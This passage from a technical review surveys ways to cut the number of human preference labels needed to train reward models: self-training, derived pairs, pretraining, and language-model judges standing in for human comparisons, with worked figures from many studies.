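In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, so Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which ones are. Their method keeps the labels that look reliable, obtains correct answers for the 20% of problems where a wrong label would distort training most, and discards the rest. This consistently beat training only on the model's own labels. The collapse may be less of a danger for a reward model that labels a fixed set of pairs, because its mistakes don't change which answers it labels next.

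### Self-training for language models

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied pseudo-labelling to a fixed pool of about 700,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on a fraction of the labels, had it label the remaining pairs, kept the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, and trained it again on these and the original labels. They did this three times. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

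| Reward model | Labels used | Those labels only | After three rounds of pseudo-labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Pseudo-labels closed about three quarters of the gap for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. Some of the gain may come from extra training on the original labels, because every round reused them.

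In the Llama experiment, the model came close to full performance with a sixteenth of the labels. He and colleagues chose that fraction because a quarter of the labels already left little room for improvement. If 175,000 labels are nearly as good as 700,000, the real saving is closer to fourfold than sixteenfold.

Self-labelling can also raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on difficult pairs. He and colleagues ran the same procedure on PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, without giving it any new labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%, mostly because of a large gain on safety questions. On the hard chat questions, it fell from 53% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute such declines to answer length, because the better answers tend to be long on the ordinary chat questions and short on the hard ones.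 If that is right, PairRM's own labels strengthened its preference for long answers. Llama improved on both kinds of question, so a larger model may be able to learn the difference.

### Labelling one answer at a time

Most of the text available for training comes as single answers, not pairs. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label these answers with a reward cut-off. Their method, SSPO, sets the cut-off at the value that best separates the rewards of winning and losing answers in the human-labelled pairs. It treats unlabelled answers with rewards above the cut-off as winners and those below it as losers. Training starts with the labelled pairs alone and gradually gives more weight to these pseudo-labels as the reward function improves.

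With 1% of the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, SSPO trained a better 7-billion-parameter model than strong existing methods did with 10%. But SSPO also had more text to learn from, because standard methods such as direct preference optimisation can't use single answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the pseudo-labels were accurate.

A cut-off only makes sense if rewards are comparable across prompts, and comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't ensure this. A reward model can score two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a cut-off of 50 would label both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by penalising the square of each labelled pair's average reward. The penalty pulls both pairs in the example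 towards +0.5 and −0.5.

In their experiments, they trained reward models for individual users on two datasets, with two settings for each. Pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for the users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. In both cases the software kept only labels it rated as confident, so filtering by confidence alone did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Without pseudo-labels, the penalty made almost no difference.

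On one dataset, made up of real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7% with 100 labels per user. It is hard to say how many comparisons this saves, because without pseudo-labels, accuracy was no higher with 150 labels (69.1%) than with 100.

The source of the unlabelled answers also matters. In a test with simulated users, 20% of whose labels were deliberately wrong, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they came from other models.

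### Pairs that follow from earlier answers

Earlier answers often imply others, so software can add the implied pairs to the training data without relying on the reward model's predictions. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method based on this idea. Its better version compares each new clip with the best clip so far. If the new clip wins, it also counts as beating every clip that the previous best had beaten, directly or indirectly.

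For clips in random order, N answers give on average

2 × (N + 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N + 1)))

training pairs. That is 2.3 pairs from two answers and about 192 from 100, approaching two pairs per answer. A simpler version, which compares each new clip with the previous one, approaches 1.39.

These derived pairs raise the same puzzle as pseudo-labels. Any reward model that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so the extra pair is redundant once the model has learned the other two. Before then, it gives the model another correct example, whereas a pseudo-label would only repeat the model's guess. Some of the gain could also come from the method changing which questions people answer, since every comparison involves the best clip so far.

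Over ten runs per task with a simulated labeller, the better version of SeqRank raised the average reward on five movement tasks by 29% compared with independent pairs. Almost two thirds of this increase came from a single task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, and without it the improvement was 13%. On six robot-arm tasks, the average success rate rose from 66% to 82%. In a study, 35 participants gave the method 3.9 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 2.2 for independent pairs, and said that comparing each clip with their favourite was convenient.

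Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and sort the clips completely by binary insertion. Their method, LiRE, gets about 11 training pairs from each answer, but people see fewer clips because finding each clip's place takes several comparisons. With 500 answers, LiRE covers about 237 clips, while independent pairs cover 1,000. On robot-arm tasks, 200 answers with LiRE still gave better results than 1,000 answers about independent pairs.

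Part of that gain comes from a new formula rather than from ranking. LiRE replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)), which widens the gaps between high rewards. On a button-pressing task for a robot arm, with 500 answers, the new formula alone raised the success rate from 10% to 37%, and adding the ranked lists raised it to 67%.

Another option is to ask people for a ranking directly. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, a 2019 study of simulated driving and lunar landing, ranking three options taught the system as much as picking the best of five. This is roughly as expected, since a ranking of three has six possible outcomes and a choice among five has five. Longer rankings should teach more, but *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) reports that several earlier theoretical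 guarantees did not improve with more options.

### When preferences are not transitive

Deriving pairs from a sorted list yields more training pairs per answer, but one wrong answer can also yield several wrong pairs. Suppose that LiRE has sorted nine clips and is placing a tenth, which is better than all of them. If the person makes a mistake in the first comparison, which is with the fifth clip, the new clip ends up just below the fifth. The list then produces five wrong training pairs, whereas a mistake in an independent comparison would have produced one.

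LiRE's performance nevertheless fell less than that of independent pairs when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the simulated answers at random. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% of answers flipped did better than independent pairs with none flipped. LiRE uses each clip in many pairs, which probably helps random errors cancel out.

If a person's preferences form a consistent cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the derived label for A and C is wrong every time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites evidence of such cycles in both human and language-model judgements. No reward model that gives each clip a single number can represent a cycle, but asking about all three pairs exposes the conflict. The best fit then gives A, B and C equal rewards and predicts 0.5 for every pair. If the software asks only about A and B and about B and C, and derives the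 third label, the data look consistent and the reward model makes confident predictions based on a ranking the person doesn't hold.

SeqRank and LiRE also can't make much use of comparisons already collected as separate pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that both need control over which questions people answer. LiRE needs each answer before it can choose the next question in a list, so annotators can work in parallel only on separate lists.

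## How much does pretraining save before the first question is asked?

A simulated robot can learn to move before anyone judges how it moves, and a language model can learn what a good explanation looks like before anyone compares two of its answers. Researchers pretrain three different things:

- the policy, so that the first clips people see contain something worth comparing
- the reward model's representation, which is its internal description of behaviour or text
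- the whole reward model, on preferences about other tasks

Pretraining the policy or the representation needs no preference labels, but pretraining the whole reward model needs labels from earlier tasks, sometimes millions of them. None of these labels come from the new task. The largest reported saving on a new task is twentyfold. Savings usually shrink when people give more answers or when the new task differs from the earlier ones.

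### Clips worth comparing

An untrained simulated robot twitches at random. Clips of it show few of the positions it could reach, and people struggle to say which of two twitches is closer to walking, so the reward model learns very little from the first answers. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues let the robot explore for 10,000 time steps before anyone compares clips. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, where a state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds.

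The goal is to maximise the entropy of the visited states, −E[log p(s)], where p(s) is how densely the robot's experience covers the neighbourhood of state s. The software can't compute p(s) exactly, but it can measure how far s is from states already in memory. Suppose that the k-th nearest of N stored states is at distance R. Then about k states lie in a ball of radius R, whose volume in q dimensions grows like R^q. The density is therefore roughly proportional to k / (N R^q), and −log p(s) is q log R plus a constant. Dropping the constants gives PEBBLE's exploration reward:

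r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest neighbour of s. A state in a crowded region earns little and an isolated one earns more.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The rewards stored with old experience come from outdated versions of the reward model, and Christiano's team avoided this problem by using reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour. PEBBLE instead stores all its experience and recalculates the rewards each time the reward model changes. The policy can then learn from experience it gathered during exploration, before any reward model existed.

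Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their updated version of Christiano's method, on three walking and running tasks, with ten runs each. A simulated labeller judged 1,400, 700 or 400 comparisons for PEBBLE and 2,100 or 1,400 for Preference PPO. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as its underlying learning algorithm did with the true reward function, but Preference PPO did worse than its own algorithm did with the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

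The two methods differ in too many ways for this result to measure the effect of pretraining. Two other tests isolate that effect better. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved it on two of the three tasks. On Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling stored experience brought a large improvement, and adding pretraining then raised both the speed of learning and the final performance. Neither test shows how many comparisons pretraining saved. Measuring that would require running PEBBLE with and without pretraining at several comparison budgets.

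Lee and colleagues also taught robots behaviours for which the benchmark has no reward function. They used 50 comparisons to make a cart swing a pole, 50 to make a one-legged robot do a backflip, and 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a front leg. They used another 200 to teach the two-legged Walker to use both legs, after it had reached the maximum score on the benchmark's own reward function by walking on one. Christiano's team had needed 900 comparisons for a backflip, 18 times as many. But Lee and colleagues made the comparisons themselves and knew what the method needed, and the saving comes from PEBBLE as a whole, not pretraining alone.

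Exploration helps less on robot-arm tasks, for which PEBBLE used between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons each. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, left it out of their experiments because it had not improved results much on such tasks. They suggest that a running robot can quickly visit enough of its possible states, while an arm has to find and handle a particular object. The entropy reward can be as high for reaching a new position in empty air as for moving a drawer.

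The agent can instead explore after the first answers arrive. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an exploration bonus, based on the ensemble of reward models, to the learned reward. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this bonus on top of PEBBLE. The bonus almost doubled the score on Quadruped with 500 comparisons, but made little difference on any of the three walking and running tasks with 50. It is therefore a poor substitute for exploring before the first question.

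### What exploration can save in theory

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many comparisons are enough if all the exploration comes first. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. The agent explores without any reward until it can predict what each available policy would do.
2. The software picks pairs of policies to compare by D-optimal design, applied to the difference between their average features.
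3. It runs each pair of policies once, and people compare the results.
4. It fits the reward weights to the answers and works out the best policy for them.

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the final policy must come within ε of the best possible reward. An earlier algorithm, which asked for a comparison every time it gathered new experience, needed on the order of

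(S²A d + κ²d²) / ε²

comparisons, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and κ again reflects how lopsided the comparisons can be. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm needs only κ²d² / ε².

In a world with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, where rewards differ by at most 1, pretraining removes a term of 100 million and leaves one of about 2,600. The agent still has to gather as much experience as before, but people don't have to judge most of it, because the agent no longer needs their answers to learn how the world works.

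These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and episode length, which appears in the full bound to the fifth power. The κ² term can also become very large. If rewards can differ by 5 instead of 1, the number of comparisons rises about 870-fold. Zhan and colleagues reduce this by having people compare two actions in the same situation instead of two whole runs, since one bad action usually loses less reward than a bad run. But the person must then judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards.

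Zhan and colleagues' theory allows people to answer all the questions in one batch because it assumes known features and exploration thorough enough to cover every policy the agent might later choose. Without those assumptions, labels collected only at the start gave poor results in Christiano's experiments. PEBBLE's 10,000 pretraining steps don't guarantee such coverage, and it collects labels throughout training.

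### Learning how the world moves

PEBBLE's exploration changes the clips, but its reward model still starts from random weights and learns only from the labelled clips. Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, also trains the reward model on the unlabelled experience. A network encodes the current state and action, and learns to predict its own encoding of the next state. The reward is a weighted sum of the encoded features, with weights fitted to people's answers. Actions with similar outcomes should get similar encodings, so an answer about one also applies to the other. REED repeats the prediction training before every batch of questions, using all the experience so far.

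The distillation version is trained to make the predicted encoding match the real one, and the contrastive version is trained to pick out the real next state from a set of alternatives. The table gives performance as a percentage of what an agent achieved with the true reward function, over ten runs with an error-free simulated labeller. The small and large budgets were 50 and 500 comparisons for the first three tasks, and 2,500 and 10,000 for the two robot-arm tasks.

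| Task | PEBBLE, small budget | PEBBLE, large budget | REED (distillation), small budget | REED (contrastive), small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 21 | 74 | 66 | 62 |
| Quadruped | 38 | 56 | 65 | 31 |
| Cheetah | 35 | 86 | 63 | 70 |
| Button Press | 37 | 66 | collapsed | 49 |
| Sweep Into | 15 | 28 | collapsed | 21 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim that 50 comparisons with REED match 500 without it on all three walking and running tasks. These results support that only for Quadruped, and only with the distillation version. They also give REED's score there as 83%, but the table of results lists that score for a rival method. The claim holds up better when the reward model is given camera images instead of joint angles, where REED beat PEBBLE with a tenth of the comparisons on all three tasks.

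Even where REED did not reduce the comparisons needed tenfold, it often doubled or tripled performance with 50 comparisons. Its distillation version also did better than SURF's pseudo-labels on all three tasks. The improvement seems to come from learning about movement. A control that trained the reward model on altered copies of the images, without predicting anything, helped on Walker with 1,000 comparisons but not with 50.

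The robot-arm results show how this kind of pretraining can fail. An arm's surroundings barely change from one moment to the next, so a network can predict the next encoding almost perfectly by giving every state the same encoding. The distillation version did this, which left the reward model no way to tell good behaviour from bad.

### Starting from a larger language model

For text, the usual representation comes from a pretrained language model. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on comparisons. The pretrained model already encodes some information about grammar, facts and arguments, so the comparisons are needed mainly to determine which of these matter to people.

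*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how the size of the language model affects the number of labels needed. It compares reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, trained on three public datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The table gives their average accuracy on eight tests in which one answer is known to be correct, such as mathematics and coding problems, and their accuracy on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Both measures are adjusted for differences in length and formatting.

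| Test | Parameters | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | 7 billion | 67.3% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| Known correct answers | 72 billion | 69.7% | 72.2% | 78.1% |
| People's votes | 7 billion | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| People's votes | 72 billion | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

On the questions with known answers, the larger model did about as well with 100,000 labels as the smaller one did with 800,000, but on people's votes it needed more than 100,000 to catch up. The larger model's advantage on known answers grew from 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points as the number of labels increased, so a large model seems to learn more from each label, however many it is given.

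The eightfold saving is approximate, because the datasets differ in prompts and labelling as well as size. The smaller model was just as accurate on people's votes with 7,000 labels as with 100,000, which suggests that the 7,000 were better labels for this purpose.

### Borrowing from earlier tasks

A robot that can already open windows and drawers should need fewer comparisons to learn to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh put this into practice with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. If Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from earlier task i, L is the loss and ψ are the reward model's weights, pretraining repeats the update

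ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ).

The expression ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) gives the weights after one step of learning on task i. The update therefore improves the reward model's performance after it has begun to adapt. Ordinary pretraining on tasks that require an object to be in different places might produce a compromise that suits none of them.

On a new task, the software resets the reward model to its pretrained weights after each batch of answers and adapts it again to all the answers so far. A version that started from the same weights but continued with ordinary training instead generally beat PEBBLE, but did worse than the full method.

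Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new robot-arm tasks, with a simulated labeller and five runs per task. It did about as well as PEBBLE did with its largest budgets, using a twentieth as many comparisons. On five of the six tasks it also matched an agent trained on the true reward function. On three, cutting the number of comparisons by a further half made almost no difference. But a twentieth of a 50,000-comparison budget is still 2,500 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of one person.

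Pretraining used far more comparisons than it saved on any one task. It covered ten earlier tasks, each in 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. On a task where PEBBLE needs 50,000 comparisons, the method saves 47,500. If people had labelled the pretraining comparisons, the method would have to be used on 32 such tasks before it reduced the total number people labelled. In the experiment, labelling them took almost no effort because the earlier tasks had known reward functions. If a developer has trained policies for the earlier tasks but no reward functions, Hejna and Sadigh suggest marking behaviour from a task's own policy as better than behaviour from another task's policy.

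The saving also depends on how similar the tasks are. In one experiment, a robot pretrained on ten other speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second, learned to run at 1.5 with only about 100 comparisons. PEBBLE was still far from matching that result after 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better if the new task is very different from the old ones.

Pretraining can be misleading even when a new task resembles the earlier ones. In a trial with human answers, PEBBLE made progress on closing a door but none on closing a window. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because an arm can close a door by slamming into it, whereas their pretrained reward model rewarded grasping the handle first, as the earlier tasks had required. In both tasks, however, pretraining made the questions easier to answer. It drew the arm towards objects, so the clips differed visibly,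 and the person skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes.

After training in simulation, the method also beat PEBBLE on a real robot arm. It brought the arm or a block closer than PEBBLE did to all four test positions, but its average final distances ranged from 5.6 to 18.8 centimetres. The researchers had defined success as within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing, so none of the averages met the standard.

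In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) apply meta-learning to the policy rather than the reward model, so that the policy adapts directly to people's comparisons. They report that their method needs substantially less feedback than other methods and tolerates more wrong answers. Hejna and Sadigh argue that adapting a policy is likely to take more comparisons than adapting a reward model, because reinforcement learning is the harder problem.

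### Learning from votes on the internet

Websites are a large, free source of preference comparisons for language models. Stack Exchange users vote on answers, so any two answers to the same question with different scores form a comparison. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used millions of these pairs for preference model pretraining, a stage between ordinary language-model training and training on the target comparisons. They also used Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages from before and after editors removed vandalism.

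They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on summaries, common-sense completions and ethical judgements. With 500 training pairs for the new task, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less from it.

The votes worked better when the researchers discarded some of the information in them. They trained the model to prefer answer A labelled "good" to A labelled "bad", and answer B labelled "bad" to B labelled "good", instead of training it to rank A above B. This raised accuracy on the new tasks by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues think that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed ranking that it must unlearn if the new task ranks answers differently. An experiment with artificial data appeared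 to confirm this.

Pretraining data can also teach the reward model a shortcut. Another test paired Reddit comments written by people with comments written by a language model, and always marked the person's comment as better. Pretraining on these pairs worked much better for the common-sense test, where a language model had written all the wrong answers, but its benefit for ethical judgements, which involved no model-written text, was unclear. The reward model had probably learned in part to recognise machine-written text, which is of little use when both answers come from the same language model.

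Wang and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, with 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They chose the site after comparing three sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, the model scored 84% with Stack Exchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora. Training only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 83%, so the model learned much about good answers that did not depend on the subject.

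They then continued training on the same three datasets as before. The table shows how many percentage points the pretraining on votes added.

| Test | Parameters | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | 7 billion | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Known correct answers | 72 billion | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| People's votes | 7 billion | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
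| People's votes | 72 billion | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

With pretraining and 7,000 labels, the larger model scored 74.9% on questions with known answers. Without pretraining, it scored 72.2% with 100,000 labels and 78.1% with 800,000. The three ranked in the same order on people's votes. Pretraining appears to reduce the labels needed more than fourteenfold, though again the smaller dataset may simply have better labels. With 800,000 labels, most of the gain from pretraining disappeared.

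More votes did not always make a better reward model. Before any further training, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on questions with known answers, but not on tests of people's or GPT-4's preferences. Part of the reason is that the model relied less on length as training went on. Early in training, it chose correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had more votes, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one did, and the second figure later rose. This is an improvement if length is a distraction, but it lowers the score on tests whose judges like long answers. When the researchers used the reward model to choose among 256 answers, the best results on one such test came after 600,000 pairs, compared with about 10 million on another test whose judge was told to value conciseness.

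Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each kind of reward model, using their own company's comparisons. Pretraining on votes raised the policy's scores on all five of their internal tests, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for open questions to 7.9 points for coding. They note that developers can now check most mathematics and coding answers automatically and so depend less on reward models there. Some of the largest gains therefore came on tasks where human comparisons are least needed.

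## Can a language model's judgements stand in for human comparisons?

Developers can use a pretrained language model to label comparisons, as well as to provide a reward model's starting weights. They show it two answers, ask which is better and use its reply as the label. These labels draw on knowledge from outside the comparisons, unlike the labels a reward model gives its own pairs, which only repeat what it has already learned. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Many experiments on query selection, including that of Melikidze and colleagues, already take all their labels from a language model.

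### Labelling pairs from written instructions

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first large project of this kind. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, a language model made all the judgements about which answer was less harmful, following about 16 written principles. People still compared answers for helpfulness, so the final chatbot learned from both kinds of label. The project did not test whether AI labels were as good as human ones.

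Lee and colleagues did test this, using AI labels for helpfulness and summaries as well. The method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their labelling procedure has five steps:

1. The software gives the language model instructions, a text or conversation, and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2.
2. The model writes down its thoughts on which answer is better and why.
3. The software adds these thoughts to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the model's next word is "1" or "2". It rescales the two so that they sum to one.
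4. It repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order.
5. It averages the two results for each answer and uses the average as the label.

Steps 4 and 5 control for position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label for A is the average, 0.7. If the model always gives the first answer 0.9, A gets 0.9 and then 0.1, so the label is 0.5. Averaging removes the bias, but a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to score the two answers equally, even if one is much better.

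The largest labeller, PaLM 2 L, agreed with people on 78% of pairs of summaries, compared with 74% for a smaller version and 63% for the smallest. The test included only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower. Having the model write down its reasons first usually raised agreement a little. Adding worked examples to the prompt often didn't help, and adding eight lowered agreement on summaries from 77% to 70%.

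### Judging what an agent does

A language model can read a description of what a robot did, though it can't watch the robot. Motif, which Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to NetHack, a difficult exploration game that prints short messages about events. A language model compares pairs of messages, and a reward model learns from its choices. An agent trained only on the resulting rewards reached a higher game score than one trained directly to maximize the score.

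RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the messages with camera images. The software gives a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, two images and a sentence describing the goal, such as folding a cloth. The model picks the image that is closer to the goal, and the software discards pairs for which it picks neither. The rest of the method resembles PEBBLE, with the vision-language model in place of the person.

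Neither method needs human comparisons, but each judge can assess only the input it is given. A message or a single image can show that a drawer is open, but not whether the robot opened it smoothly, while people who compare clips can judge both.

### Asking people better questions

Language models can also help people give more informative answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and three colleagues had a language model interview each person and then predict what that person would want in new cases. The model could ask open or yes-or-no questions, or invent borderline cases for the person to judge. In experiments on topics such as article recommendations and moral judgements, the interviews were often more informative than labelled examples or unprompted written instructions.

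The answer to an open question can provide more than one bit of information, which is the most a single comparison can provide. A reader who says "I never read about celebrities" settles thousands of possible comparisons between articles. But writing a sentence takes longer than clicking, and open questions work only for preferences that people can put into words.

### Direct comparisons with human labels

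Lee and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, once with the original human labels and once with AI labels. They then trained a policy on each reward model and had people judge the results.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
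| Harmless conversation: share of answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance. In direct comparisons, the policy trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness.

The AI labels matched the human ones for helpfulness only 69% of the time. But the human labels came from Anthropic's annotators, each of whom picks the better answer only about 76% of the time by the rough estimate given earlier. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the annotators', 69% agreement means that the AI picks the better answer about 87% of the time, which is more often than a single annotator does.

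A labeller's agreement with people was a poor predictor of the policy's quality. The smallest labeller agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, but the policy trained with it beat the starting model 68% of the time. When this labeller scored answers directly during training, without a reward model, the figure rose to 74%. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

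A more recent comparison was less favourable to AI labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained language models by direct preference optimisation, with labels from either GPT-4o or people. On Reddit summaries, the win rate against the starting model was 60.2% with human labels and 59.2% with AI labels. On Anthropic's conversations, it was 55.7% with human labels and 49.2% with AI labels, so training on AI labels brought no improvement. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the outputs, which if anything should have favoured the AI labels.

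### Where current judges still depart from people

Averaging over both orders corrects for position bias, which is now one of the smaller problems. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on 400 items and found position biases of at most 0.04 and style biases of 0.10 to 0.76. Three of the judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Changes to the judging procedure significantly improved the results in five combinations of model and method, by 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

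A developer can't detect a language model judge's bias from its choices alone. If long answers win most of the time, the judge may be biased towards length, or the long answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the data fit both explanations, so any correction depends on an assumption. A developer can test that assumption with a few trusted labels, or show the judge the same content in two forms, so that any preference between them must come from the form.

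Language models judge questions of fact better than questions of taste. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models without human guidance agreed with carefully checked human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. Judging of objective pairs has improved quickly as models have become more capable. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs in which one answer is correct, the paper lists GPT-4o as picking the correct answer 60% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, 86% of the time.

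Expert decisions without a single correct answer remain harder. *EuroExec* (2026) found that frontier language models fell short of experts on the kinds of decisions European executives make. The one AI judge the researchers tried also showed the biases known from earlier work.

### What a correlation of 0.7 is worth

Suppose that a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot to the old one. People compare n pairs of answers, and a language model judges those and a further N pairs. Let h be 1 if a person prefers the new chatbot and 0 otherwise, and let a be the AI's score for the same pair. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse this estimate:

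λ × (average of a over the N extra pairs) + average of (h − λa) over the n human-labelled pairs.

The first term uses the cheap judgements. The second uses the human labels to measure how far those judgements are off and corrects for it. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. With the best choice of λ, its variance is

(variance of h / n) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI scores. When N is very large, the bracket approaches 1 − ρ², so each human label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) ordinary ones.

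If AI judgements have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels, an unlimited number of them makes each human label worth 1 / 0.51, or about 1.96, human labels used alone. With 400 human labels alone and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Adding unlimited AI judgements reduces it to 1.8 points, as 784 human labels would. Each human label would be worth 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. With only 4,000 extra AI judgements and a correlation of 0.7, each human label is worth 1.8.

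If each chatbot wins half the time according to both the people and the judge, a correlation of 0.7 means they agree on 85% of pairs. But if people prefer the new chatbot 85% of the time, a judge that always picks it also agrees with them on 85% of pairs, while providing no information.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the saving can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

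In practice, a language model's judgements often reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two. In simulations with 15 to 200 human labels, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that adding the model's judgements made each human label worth less than 1.25 labels used alone when the correlation between the two was below about 0.45. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested a version of the correction on real human comparisons. The model's choices correlated only weakly with people's, and the correction helped only slightly. A method that first learned which comparisons the model and people agreed on did much better.

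### Why a reward model is different

A few hundred human labels can measure a language model judge's bias in estimating an average well, because that bias is a single number. But a reward model has to score every kind of answer, so training one requires measuring the judge's bias on each kind.

The formula for an average extends to other quantities, but ρ then becomes the correlation between the human answers' influence on the estimate and the AI answers' influence on it. In a reward model, every weight has its own correlation. Suppose that a judge's answers match people's preferences on style but don't depend on factual accuracy. With the judge's answers added, each human label might then give as much information as three human labels alone about the weight on style, but only as much as one about the weight on accuracy, even if the overall correlation is high.

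The same correction to the training loss would be right on average for any reward model fixed in advance. But the reward model is fitted to the labels, and a large network can fit random noise in a small human sample as easily as the judge's real bias.

AI labels can also be worth far more than a doubling. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a language model's knowledge by its equivalent sample size, the number of training examples another algorithm needs to predict people's behaviour as well. A language model may be worth thousands of examples before anyone has labelled any. With more data, a flexible enough algorithm eventually overtakes the language model. For training, then, a language model's judgements are more like an initial set of examples than a multiplier on every human label.

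### Sending the right pairs to people

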